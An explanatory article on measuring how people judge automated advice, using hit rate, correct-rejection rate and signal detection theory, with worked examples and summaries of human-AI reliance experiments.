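# Hit rate and correct-rejection rate as measures of how people judge automated advice

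## What the two rates measure

Hit rate and correct-rejection rate measure how people use advice from an automated system. For example, a dermatologist might look at a photograph of a skin lesion alongside a program's verdict that it is malignant. The person who gets the recommendation (the reviewer) accepts or rejects it. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Both terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes/no decisions on uncertain evidence.

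According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts is to have a machine recommend and a person make the final decision. The person must then tell good advice from bad, and can fail by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Correcting one of these errors can easily make the other worse, so each needs its own rate.

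### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Hit | False rejection |
| **Advice is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

To fill in the table, an experimenter needs correct answers that depend on neither the system nor the reviewer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and three automotive experts who had not seen that advice decided the correct answer for each car.

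The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of right recommendations, and the false-rejection rate is 1 minus the hit rate. The correct-rejection rate is the number of correct rejections divided by the number of wrong recommendations, and the false-acceptance rate is 1 minus the correct-rejection rate. Because the two rates from each row of the table add up to 1, only one rate per row is independent.

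The vocabulary varies between fields. Many papers call a false acceptance a "false alarm" and a false rejection a "miss". Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that medical researchers call the hit rate of a diagnostic test its "sensitivity" and the correct-rejection rate its "specificity". But in signal detection theory "sensitivity" has a different meaning, which comes up below.

The false-acceptance rate measures overreliance (accepting wrong advice), and the false-rejection rate measures underreliance (rejecting right advice). But researchers also calculate overreliance and underreliance with other denominators. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Of the cases where the AI was also wrong, it defines overreliance as the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees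 and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides by all the initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong.

These two definitions can give very different figures. Suppose a reviewer in a yes/no task initially disagrees with the system 50 times, and the system is wrong in 10 of those cases. The reviewer switches to the system's answer in 5 of the 10. Overreliance is then 50% (5 of 10) under the first definition and 10% (5 of 50) under the second, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing figures across papers.

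### Why one figure is not enough

In a hypothetical yes/no task with 200 recommendations, 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts 144 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 128 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. A third reviewer accepts all 200 recommendations without looking at them.

| | Hits (of 160) | Correct rejections (of 40) | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Correct decisions | Agreement with the system |
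|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 144 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 160 (80%) | 84% |
| Reviewer B | 128 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 160 (80%) | 68% |
| Accepts everything | 160 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 160 (80%) | 100% |

All three end up with the same accuracy, and one of them did no reviewing at all. The reason is simple arithmetic. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the correct decisions are the hits plus the correct rejections:

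accuracy = 0.8 × hit rate + 0.2 × correct-rejection rate

Compared with A, reviewer B has 16 fewer hits and 16 more correct rejections, so the total is the same. But the choice of reviewer could still matter a great deal. If each wrong recommendation is a cancer that the program has called harmless, A misses 24 cancers and B misses 8. The formula doesn't hold for tasks with more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

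Agreement with the system does differ between the three reviewers, but it rises with every acceptance, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Reviewer A's 84% means 168 acceptances. If those included all the right recommendations, A made 192 correct decisions; if they included all the wrong ones, A made only 128. The same level of agreement could therefore mean anything from 64% to 96% accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general version of this argument. The range is widest when people follow the system exactly as often as it is right. In the example above, a reviewer who accepted 80% of the advice would match the system's 80% accuracy and sound well calibrated, yet could be correct on anywhere from 60% to 100% of the cases.

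In a yes/no task, anyone who knows the accuracy, the agreement and the share of recommendations that are wrong can calculate the two rates. Accuracy or agreement alone is not enough.

Reporting just one of the two rates doesn't help either, because a person can get a perfect hit rate by accepting everything or a perfect correct-rejection rate by rejecting everything. Still, one-sided reporting is common. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that had objectively measured whether people's reliance was appropriate. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, and only 8 reported underreliance.

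### Signal detection theory

The theory took shape in the early 1950s. Landy traces it to mathematicians and engineers working on signals in noisy communication channels, with two founding papers in 1954. In the usual example, a radar operator sees a blip and has to decide whether it is an aircraft or noise.

Psychologists had an older version of the same problem. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation), proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. On this view, the frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart the two sensations typically are. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets combined the two lines of work for yes/no tasks, in which an observer says whether a faint stimulus was present.

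Landy explains the idea with the example of a walk on a foggy night. The walker hears what might be footsteps, sees what might be an outline, and has to judge whether somebody is there. The theory treats these clues as adding up to a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from night to night, and some empty streets produce stronger evidence than some occupied ones.

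The same model applies to advice. A reviewer forms an impression of how sound a recommendation is, perhaps from how well it matches the photograph or whether the explanation is coherent. In the standard model, a plot of these impressions has one bell curve for right recommendations and another, further to the left, for wrong ones. The curves overlap because some wrong recommendations are convincing and some right ones look odd.

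The reviewer still has to answer yes or no, so they need a threshold. They accept the advice if their impression is stronger than the threshold and reject it if it is weaker. The hit rate is the share of the right-advice curve that lies above the threshold, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of the wrong-advice curve that lies below it.

Two separate properties of the reviewer determine both rates:

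- **Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. It measures how well the reviewer tells right advice from wrong. At zero the curves coincide and the reviewer might as well toss a coin.
- **Response bias**, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures a general inclination to accept or reject. When "accept" counts as the yes response, a negative c means a lean towards accepting.

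Researchers estimate sensitivity and response bias from the hit rate and the false-acceptance rate. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, instead treat the system's error as the signal.

"Bias" in this sense can be reasonable. Landy describes two good reasons for moving a threshold: how common the signal is, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It makes sense to accept recommendations on fairly weak evidence when most of them are right, and to demand stronger evidence when a false acceptance could kill someone. For an airport baggage screener the two reasons conflict, because bombs are extremely rare but missing one is a disaster.

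### How separate the two rates really are

The two rates are separate in one sense, because they are calculated from different cases. The hit rate uses only the right recommendations and the correct-rejection rate uses only the wrong ones, so nobody can deduce A's 0.40 from A's 0.90.

In another sense the two rates are linked, because the same threshold applies to both curves. Moving it to the right makes the reviewer reject more wrong advice and more right advice. Suppose reviewer A becomes stricter without getting any better at judging the advice, and both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. When the threshold reaches the midpoint between the curves, A's hit rate will have fallen from 0.90 to about 0.70, and the correct-rejection rate will have risen from 0.40 to about 0.70. By the time A rejects 80% of the wrong advice, the hit rate is down to about 0.57, and the number of correct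 decisions has fallen from 160 to roughly 124.

Reviewer B also rejects 80% of the wrong advice, but with a hit rate of 0.80. So B is better than A at telling right advice from wrong, not just stricter. B's score of 160 is partly due to an unhelpful threshold. If B relaxed that threshold enough to accept 40% of the wrong advice, the model predicts a hit rate of about 0.92 and roughly 172 correct decisions.

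A rise in one rate, taken alone, is therefore no evidence of better judgement. One example is the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which 240 participants each judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. They had advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. The extra detail was meant to help people spot bad advice.

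With the bare verdict, participants accepted 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the full display, they accepted 77.4% of the right advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% that participants would have scored by accepting everything. The correct-rejection rate fell 0.88 points for each point the hit rate rose, close to the one-for-one exchange that Mishra and colleagues would expect if people had simply agreed with the AI more often. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 with the bare verdict and 0.38 with the full display, compared with about 1.0 for reviewer A and about 1.7 for reviewer B.

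The fall in the correct-rejection rate calls for some caution, because there were far fewer wrong recommendations than right ones, and Mishra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in that rate across the four versions of the display (p = 0.218). The evidence is firmer for the effect of the separate verdicts. When they compared everyone who saw those verdicts with everyone who did not, the hit rate was higher with the verdicts (74.7% against 69.8%, p = 0.004) and the correct-rejection rate was lower (35.8% against 41.9%, p = 0.040).

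People can also set their threshold for accepting advice too high. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes, and looked at cases where a person's initial judgement conflicted with the AI's. People rejected the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted its right advice only 34% of the time. The first rate alone would suggest vigilance, but people mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong.

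## Deciding what counts as the signal

Signal detection theory needs a signal, and the researcher has to choose one. For Landy's walker in the fog it is a person in the street. When a dermatologist reviews a program's verdicts on skin lesions, the signal could be right advice, wrong advice or a malignant lesion. Researchers have used all three, and the words "hit" and "false alarm" change meaning each time:

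| | Signal | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice coding | The advice is right | Accepting right advice | Accepting wrong advice |
| Error coding | The advice is wrong | Rejecting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
| Task coding | The lesion is malignant | Calling a malignant lesion malignant | Calling a harmless lesion malignant |

Advice coding shows whether the reviewer takes good advice without also taking bad advice. Error coding shows whether the reviewer catches the system's mistakes without raising needless objections. Task coding shows whether the reviewer and the system together find the tumours.

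### Advice coding and error coding

The two codings give different names to the same judgments. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection in advice coding and a hit in error coding, so the correct-rejection rate in advice coding equals the hit rate in error coding. Likewise, the false-rejection rate in advice coding equals the false-alarm rate in error coding. Converting between the codings therefore requires no new data.

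Sensitivity is the same under both codings. It is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, where a z-score turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. Reviewer A accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so advice coding gives z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.03. Error coding gives z(0.40) − z(0.10), which is also 1.03. Response bias (c) changes only in sign, from −0.77 to +0.77, because a negative c means a lean towards "yes", and error coding changes the meaning of "yes" from "accept" to "reject".

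The sign of c is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the coding. A negative c means a lean towards accepting advice in Berger and colleagues, who use advice coding, but a lean towards rejecting it in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses error coding.

Chen and colleagues tested five large language models, not people, as reviewers of restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's criteria or broke exactly one, and the evidence of any violation was always visible. The experiment varied how detailed an account of the checks behind it each recommendation included, if any. The signal was a violation, so a hit meant flagging a bad recommendation. The pooled hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most detailed one, but one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. If good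 advice were the signal instead, a hit would mean accepting a good recommendation, and that model's hit rate would fall from 42% to 4%. A reader who assumed this second definition would wrongly take the pooled hit rates to mean that the models accepted nearly all good recommendations.

The two codings carry the same information, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of emphasis. Error coding suits a study of oversight, where the reviewer's job is to find failures. These can include unfair outputs, which Langer and colleagues consider alongside inaccurate ones.

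### Task coding

Task coding can give very different results for the same reviewers. In the earlier example, 160 of the 200 recommendations were right and 40 were wrong. Suppose that 100 of the lesions are malignant. The program marks 90 of these as malignant and misses 10. It also wrongly marks 30 of the 100 harmless lesions as malignant.

Suppose also that each reviewer's hit rate and correct-rejection rate stay the same whether the program calls the lesion malignant or harmless. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.40, and reviewer B has 0.80 for both.

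| Lesion | Program's verdict | Cases | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant (right) | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Malignant | Harmless (wrong) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmless | Malignant (wrong) | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 70 | 63 | 56 |

In task coding, A's hit rate is the share of malignant lesions that A ends up calling malignant. A accepts 81 of the program's correct marks and overrules 4 of its 10 misses, so the hit rate is 85 out of 100. Among the harmless lesions, A accepts 18 false marks and overrules 7 correct verdicts, so the false-alarm rate is 25 out of 100.

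For a reviewer who acts evenly in a yes/no task, the general conversion is:

task hit rate = s × h + (1 − s) × r

task false-alarm rate = f × (1 − r) + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

Here s and f are the program's hit and false-alarm rates in finding tumours (0.90 and 0.30), and h and r are the reviewer's hit and correct-rejection rates on advice. A third reviewer, who accepts all the advice, has the same tumour hit and false-alarm rates as the program.

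| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, task coding | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, task coding | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| d′, task coding | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| d′, advice or error coding | 1.03 | 1.68 | 0 |

The person who did no reviewing gets the best score under task coding. A and B score almost the same, although B is far better at telling right advice from wrong. All three make 160 correct decisions and 40 errors, so the small differences in d′ come only from how those errors divide between missed tumours and false marks.

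Even those differences would vanish with a slightly different program. If it had missed 20 tumours and wrongly marked 20 harmless lesions, all three reviewers would have had a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Nobody could tell from those figures how each reviewer had treated the advice.

Advice coding also hides what happens to the patients. B has a higher advice-coded score than A, 1.68 against 1.03, but B misses 20 tumours and A misses 15. The program had found 18 of the 20 tumours B missed, and B overruled it. The advice-coded score also does not show that neither reviewer made more correct decisions than the program would have made alone.

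The assumption of even behaviour matters here as well. Imagine reviewers C and D, who treat right advice exactly as B does and also reject 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations. C's rejections include all 10 of the program's missed tumours, while D's include only 2 of them. C ends up finding 82 tumours and D finds 74, yet their scores under advice coding are identical. (D makes up for it with fewer false marks, 14 against C's 22.)

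Task coding can show directly that a person made an automated system's results worse, which advice coding cannot. In an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), sixty students played a factory inspector who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. The experimenters controlled how well a student could do unaided by setting the overlap between the lengths of good and defective items. Students with a d′ of 1 who worked with a system whose d′ was 2.3 reached a combined d′ of 2.0, although they would have reached 2.3 by copying the light.

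Task coding also allows comparisons with procedures in which nobody receives advice. Berger and colleagues tested one in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so they have no advice to accept or reject. The procedure correctly identified a larger share of positive cases than ordinary AI advice did in all ten datasets, but a larger share of negative cases in only five.

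### Compliance and reliance

An older distinction from research on alarms separates reviewers like C and D. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* divides responses to a warning system into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting, or not taking precautions, when it is silent.

"Reliance" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing on AI advice. Most AI researchers would say that a dermatologist who accepts a false verdict of "malignant" is overrelying on the advice, but an alarm researcher would say that the dermatologist complied too readily.

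How far a person should comply with an alarm depends on the program's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true. How far they should rely on its silence depends on its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are right. In the skin-lesion example, the program raises 120 alarms, 90 of them true, so its positive predictive value is 75%. It stays silent 80 times and is right in 70 of those cases, so its negative predictive value is 87.5%.

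The reasoning follows from how a person should set a threshold. Douer and Meyer use the standard formula, which says how strong the evidence must be before it pays to answer "signal":

required evidence = (probability of no signal ÷ probability of signal) × (gain from getting a non-signal right ÷ gain from getting a signal right)

The required evidence is how many times more likely the observation must be if there is a signal than if there isn't. Each gain is the payoff for the right answer minus the payoff for the wrong one. In the factory experiment, 40% of the items were defective. Judging a good item correctly instead of incorrectly was worth 2 points, and judging a defective item correctly was worth 3. Without a light, the formula gives (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (2 ÷ 3) = 1.

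A light changes the probabilities. The weaker of the two systems in the experiment was right 60% of the time when it showed red, so after a red light the required evidence drops to (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (2 ÷ 3), or about 0.44. It was right 77% of the time when it showed green, so after a green light the requirement rises to about 2.2. The best strategy therefore uses a lower threshold after red than after green. The calculation uses only the positive predictive value after a red light and only the negative predictive value after a green one.

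This also explains why the weaker students did badly with the good system. Their two thresholds should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart but were only 2.0 apart, which means they gave the light too little weight.

### Whether compliance and reliance are independent

If people followed this logic, false alarms would reduce only their compliance and missed signals would reduce only their reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report of an experiment that appeared in a journal the following year. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. After practice, there were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and a failure occurred in half of them.

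One group of students had no help. The other three groups had a spoken alarm, which was perfect for one group, had 32 false alarms and no misses for another, and had 32 misses and no false alarms for the third. The experimenters told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect.

Misses had no visible effect on compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone system responded in 0.37 seconds on average, against 0.41 with the perfect one. False alarms reduced compliance, as expected, with responses taking 1.69 seconds on average. But they seem to have reduced reliance too. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Their joystick tracking was worse than in the perfect-alarm group even while the alarm was silent, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway.

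The students may instead have checked the gauge early to prepare for an alarm, not because they distrusted the silence. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they could expect an alarm within seconds of the start of almost every trial. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that these students decided more slowly once the alarm came, which is odd if they had prepared.

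The experiment also used extreme systems, each of which made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested systems that made both kinds in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether a 3 was present. Half the grids contained one. A red or green cue beforehand indicated whether the system had detected a 3. Students gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and got feedback after every trial.

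For two of the groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. For the other two, the rates for red and green were swapped. Each student also did some blocks without cues, and Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance and reliance as shifts in response bias from those blocks. The comparison matters because a student who agrees with a red cue may simply have seen the 3.

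Compliance was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance depended on the accuracy of the red cues (p = 0.004). When 25% of the red cues were false, students showed no reliance on green ones, although those were still right 90% of the time. The spillover again went in only one direction, but each comparison involved only 30 students, so a modest effect of misses on compliance could easily have gone undetected.

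The cause of the asymmetry is less clear. False alarms may be more noticeable than misses, but Wiczorek and colleagues displayed both cues on every trial and told students about every error, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. People may instead be especially afraid of missing something, and may stop trusting an "all clear" as soon as they have any doubt about the system.

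Wiczorek and Meyer examined this second explanation in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, using 72 students and a similar task. They described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting two kinds of tissue, and let everyone spend 2 points to see an image again. With a system prone to false alarms, students in the cancer version often rechecked after both kinds of cue. In the tissue version they rechecked much less, and the spillover disappeared. Even when both cues were equally accurate, students rechecked more often after "no target". That fits a fear of missing targets, but the results only partly matched the predictions, and the three-way interaction between risk, system and cue was not significant.

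*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, reports a contrary result. Student pilots did a tracking task while an imperfect system warned them of collisions with other aircraft. When the system produced more false alarms, the pilots complied less but tracked better, probably because the system also missed less. Between the two experiments, false alarms rose from 10 to 16 and misses fell from 10 to 4. By their counts, this lowered the positive predictive value from 78% to 72% and raised the negative predictive value from 71% to 82%. Silence had become more trustworthy, so it made sense for pilots to pay less attention to the traffic display. Wiczorek and colleagues had held the accuracy of silence constant while increasing false alarms. Designers usually can't do this, because a more sensitive alarm gives more false alarms and fewer misses.

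### How the alarm split differs from hits and correct rejections

Hit rate and correct-rejection rate group cases by whether the system's advice is correct, whereas compliance and reliance group them by what the advice is. Accepting a true alarm and accepting a false alarm both count as compliance, but the first is a hit and the second is a false acceptance.

The results of Dixon and colleagues can be sorted both ways, because they reported how often students agreed with each kind of output:

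| | True alarm | False alarm | Right silence | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0.96 | – | 0.93 | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.92 | – |
| Prone to misses | 1.00 | – | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Combining these figures, weighted by number of trials, gives the rates in advice coding. Users of the false-alarm-prone system had a hit rate of about 0.93 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.65, while users of the miss-prone system had rates of about 0.85 and 0.95. The students in the second group agreed with every true alarm and were sceptical only of silence, where scepticism was justified, but the combined rates make them look more sceptical of advice in general.

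The alarm split has the opposite weakness. A low compliance rate could mean that someone wisely ignored false alarms or that they ignored true ones. Telling these apart requires knowing the correct answers, and the analysis then needs all four columns.

### Choosing and reporting a coding

The coding should follow from the study's question. A study of how well people judge advice should use advice coding, or error coding if it is about catching failures. A study of whether a clinic would make better decisions with the program should use task coding and report the scores of the program alone and the people alone next to the combined score. If a false alarm and a miss have different consequences, as in cancer screening, the study should also report acceptance separately for each of the program's verdicts.

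A paper should state what counts as a hit, what counts as a false alarm and which response a negative c indicates a bias toward, whichever coding it uses. It should also report how many recommendations people accepted and how many they rejected for each combination of true answer and system verdict. In a yes/no task, that gives eight counts, from which readers can calculate every rate in this section.

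## Designing the trials

A trial consists of one case, one recommendation and the reviewer's response. The experimenter must decide how to establish the right answers, whether to ask for the reviewer's own opinion first, how many recommendations will be wrong, where the wrong ones will come from, what to tell reviewers about the system, and which responses to allow. Most of these decisions can change the hit rate or the correct-rejection rate even if the reviewers' skill stays the same.

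### Establishing the right answer

The right answers can come from independent experts, like those who judged the used cars for Mishra and colleagues, or researchers can build cases whose answers are known from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Crowd workers had written the fakes on request, so nobody had to judge which reviews were fake. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, invented a disease and a rule for diagnosing it. For some participants a tissue sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others the rule was reversed.

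"Right" can also have the weaker meaning of agreeing with other people's judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants from witness statements. Earlier raters had scored how strongly each statement suggested guilt or innocence, and a verdict was right if it agreed with those scores.

Reviewers may be unable to work out the correct answer to a trial, even when the researchers know it. For *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues generated fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and deliberately gave them symptoms that don't settle the diagnosis. A dengue patient can look just like an influenza patient, so a reviewer who rejects "dengue" in such a case has made a reasonable decision, but it counts as a false rejection. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish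 systematic errors, which people may be able to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. If most of a system's errors are random, researchers can infer little about the reviewer from a sensitivity near zero.

### Coincidental agreement

Suppose a dermatologist decides that a malignant lesion is harmless, then sees that the program also calls it harmless, and answers "harmless". Judged by the final answer, this is a false acceptance, but the advice changed nothing because the dermatologist and the program made the same mistake independently.

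Many experiments cannot detect this. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested written analyses by a language model as a decision aid, counts every final decision that matches a wrong recommendation as overreliance. Mishra and colleagues likewise count a participant as following the AI whenever their verdicts match. These rates validly describe what people finally decided, but "following" and "overreliance" suggest that the advice influenced those decisions, which final answers alone can't show.

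Researchers often ask participants for an initial judgement before showing them the automated advice. They call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, a name from earlier work on advice between people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features it had highlighted to show they had read it. After that, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

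### Two measures that use the initial judgement

In a yes/no task, the initial judgement, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis list them all. Reviewer A's 200 cases from the earlier example might divide like this:

| Initial judgement | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Outcome by final answer | Outcome for Schemmer and colleagues |
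|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 120 | Hit | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | False rejection | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Hit | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 16 | False rejection | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 16 | Correct rejection | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | False acceptance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | False acceptance | Left out |
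| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Correct rejection | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the initial judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own opinion. From the remaining cases they calculate two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the initial judgement was wrong and the advice right

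relative self-reliance = right initial judgements kept ÷ cases where the initial judgement was right and the advice wrong

Reviewer A's relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.60, and A's relative self-reliance is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. By these measures, which come from Schemmer and colleagues, A resists wrong advice fairly well and is somewhat slow to take right advice. Judged instead by hit rate (0.90) and correct-rejection rate (0.40), A accepts most advice, whether it is right or wrong.

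Both descriptions are accurate, and simple arithmetic connects them. A was right from the start on 75% of the cases with right advice (120 of 160) and on 50% of those with wrong advice (20 of 40). As long as A never abandons an answer that the advice confirms:

hit rate = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90

correct-rejection rate = 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

The low correct-rejection rate therefore comes mostly from A's own mistakes. The advice caused only 4 of the 24 false acceptances, and A made the other 20 errors before seeing the advice.

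A reviewer who reacts to disagreement exactly as A does but knows more about skin might initially be right on 90% of the cases with correct advice and 80% of those with wrong advice. This reviewer would have a hit rate of 0.96 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.64.

Which pair to use depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many of the program's mistakes its dermatologists accept should use the hit rate and correct-rejection rate, because these include the 20 shared errors, which also reach patients. A designer who wants to know whether an explanation changes people's minds for the better should use relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues add that separating the cases matters ethically, because a system's advice leading someone to abandon a right answer is different from that person getting it wrong alone.

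In their hotel-review experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). This resembles the stubbornness that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, to 69.5% (p = 0.54), so people don't seem to have simply become more willing to accept advice.

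The measures also have drawbacks. They are less precise because they use only 60 of reviewer A's 200 cases. They also compare people on different cases. An expert's wrong initial judgements tend to be on the hardest cases, so an expert with a low relative AI reliance may have faced harder choices than a novice with a high one. Finally, the measures leave out cases where the advice agrees with the person's initial judgement, so they miss any effect of confirmation. For example, a dermatologist who was about to order a biopsy "just in case" may decide against it once the program agrees that the lesion is harmless. Confidence ratings before and after the advice can pick up some of this effect.

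### More than two possible answers

With three options, the reviewer and the system can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a patient has influenza, but the reviewer first says "cold" and the system says "dengue". If the reviewer switches to "dengue", that is a false acceptance, but neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures includes it, because the initial judgement was wrong too.

A reviewer can also reject the advice and still lose a right answer. For example, a reviewer correctly says that a patient has a cold, but after the system says "dengue", the reviewer settles on "influenza". Relative self-reliance falls even though the reviewer never accepted the advice. In a yes/no task, 1 minus relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that people gave up for the system's wrong one. With three options, it also includes right answers that people gave up for a wrong answer the system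 didn't give. Researchers should therefore record the actual answers, not just whether each was right.

The score expected from guessing also changes with the number of options. Someone who picks every final answer at random will score about 0.5 on both measures in a yes/no task, but about 0.33 with three options, the chance level von Felten and colleagues used. Scoring above chance on only one measure is little evidence that a person can judge the advice, since someone who never changes an answer has a relative self-reliance of 1 and a relative AI reliance of 0.

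### Asking first and the alternatives

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the advice has become standard in this field. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this and 4 showed the advice at once (some did both). But asking first changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already worked through a case may anchor on their first answer, which could partly explain why their participants so rarely switched to correct advice. They recommend treating the results as an approximation of how people behave when they see the advice from the start.

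It is unclear how much it helps to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged the ingredients of meals and followed wrong advice less if they had answered before seeing it. Agudo and colleagues' own results were less encouraging. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI system, which was wrong on the third case. One group gave a verdict, then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or modify their verdict. The other group saw the assessment before giving a verdict.

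On the third case, 66% of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right at first, but only 43% were right after seeing it. In the other group, which saw the assessment from the start, 34% were right. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). Asking for a judgment first showed that the advice did harm but didn't clearly prevent it. The participants were laypeople, and physicians may react differently.

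Initial judgements also become less independent as the session goes on. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose 60 patients with each of two systems, one of which was heavily biased towards dengue. With that system, participants increasingly chose dengue even in their initial judgements, before seeing the advice for each patient. An analysis of switches would miss this influence, because someone who has absorbed the system's bias can agree with its advice without switching.

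If reviewers see the advice from the start, they have no first answer to defend, and the trial is closer to how many real systems work. The experimenter gets a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate, but can't tell which decisions the advice changed. This matters less when the task is easy. Vicente and Matute showed the AI's label above each tissue sample from the start. Participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples it labelled wrongly, compared with 5% of equally difficult samples it labelled correctly. People rarely make such mistakes on their own, so the advice was probably the main cause. For harder tasks, Schemmer and colleagues suggest using the answers people give without advice to build a statistical model that estimates what a reviewer would have said.

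The same people can also judge the same cases in separate sessions, once with advice and once without. Each person then serves as their own comparison and doesn't have to commit to an answer moments before seeing the advice. But some people will change an answer between sessions for no particular reason, which looks just like a response to advice. People may also remember the cases.

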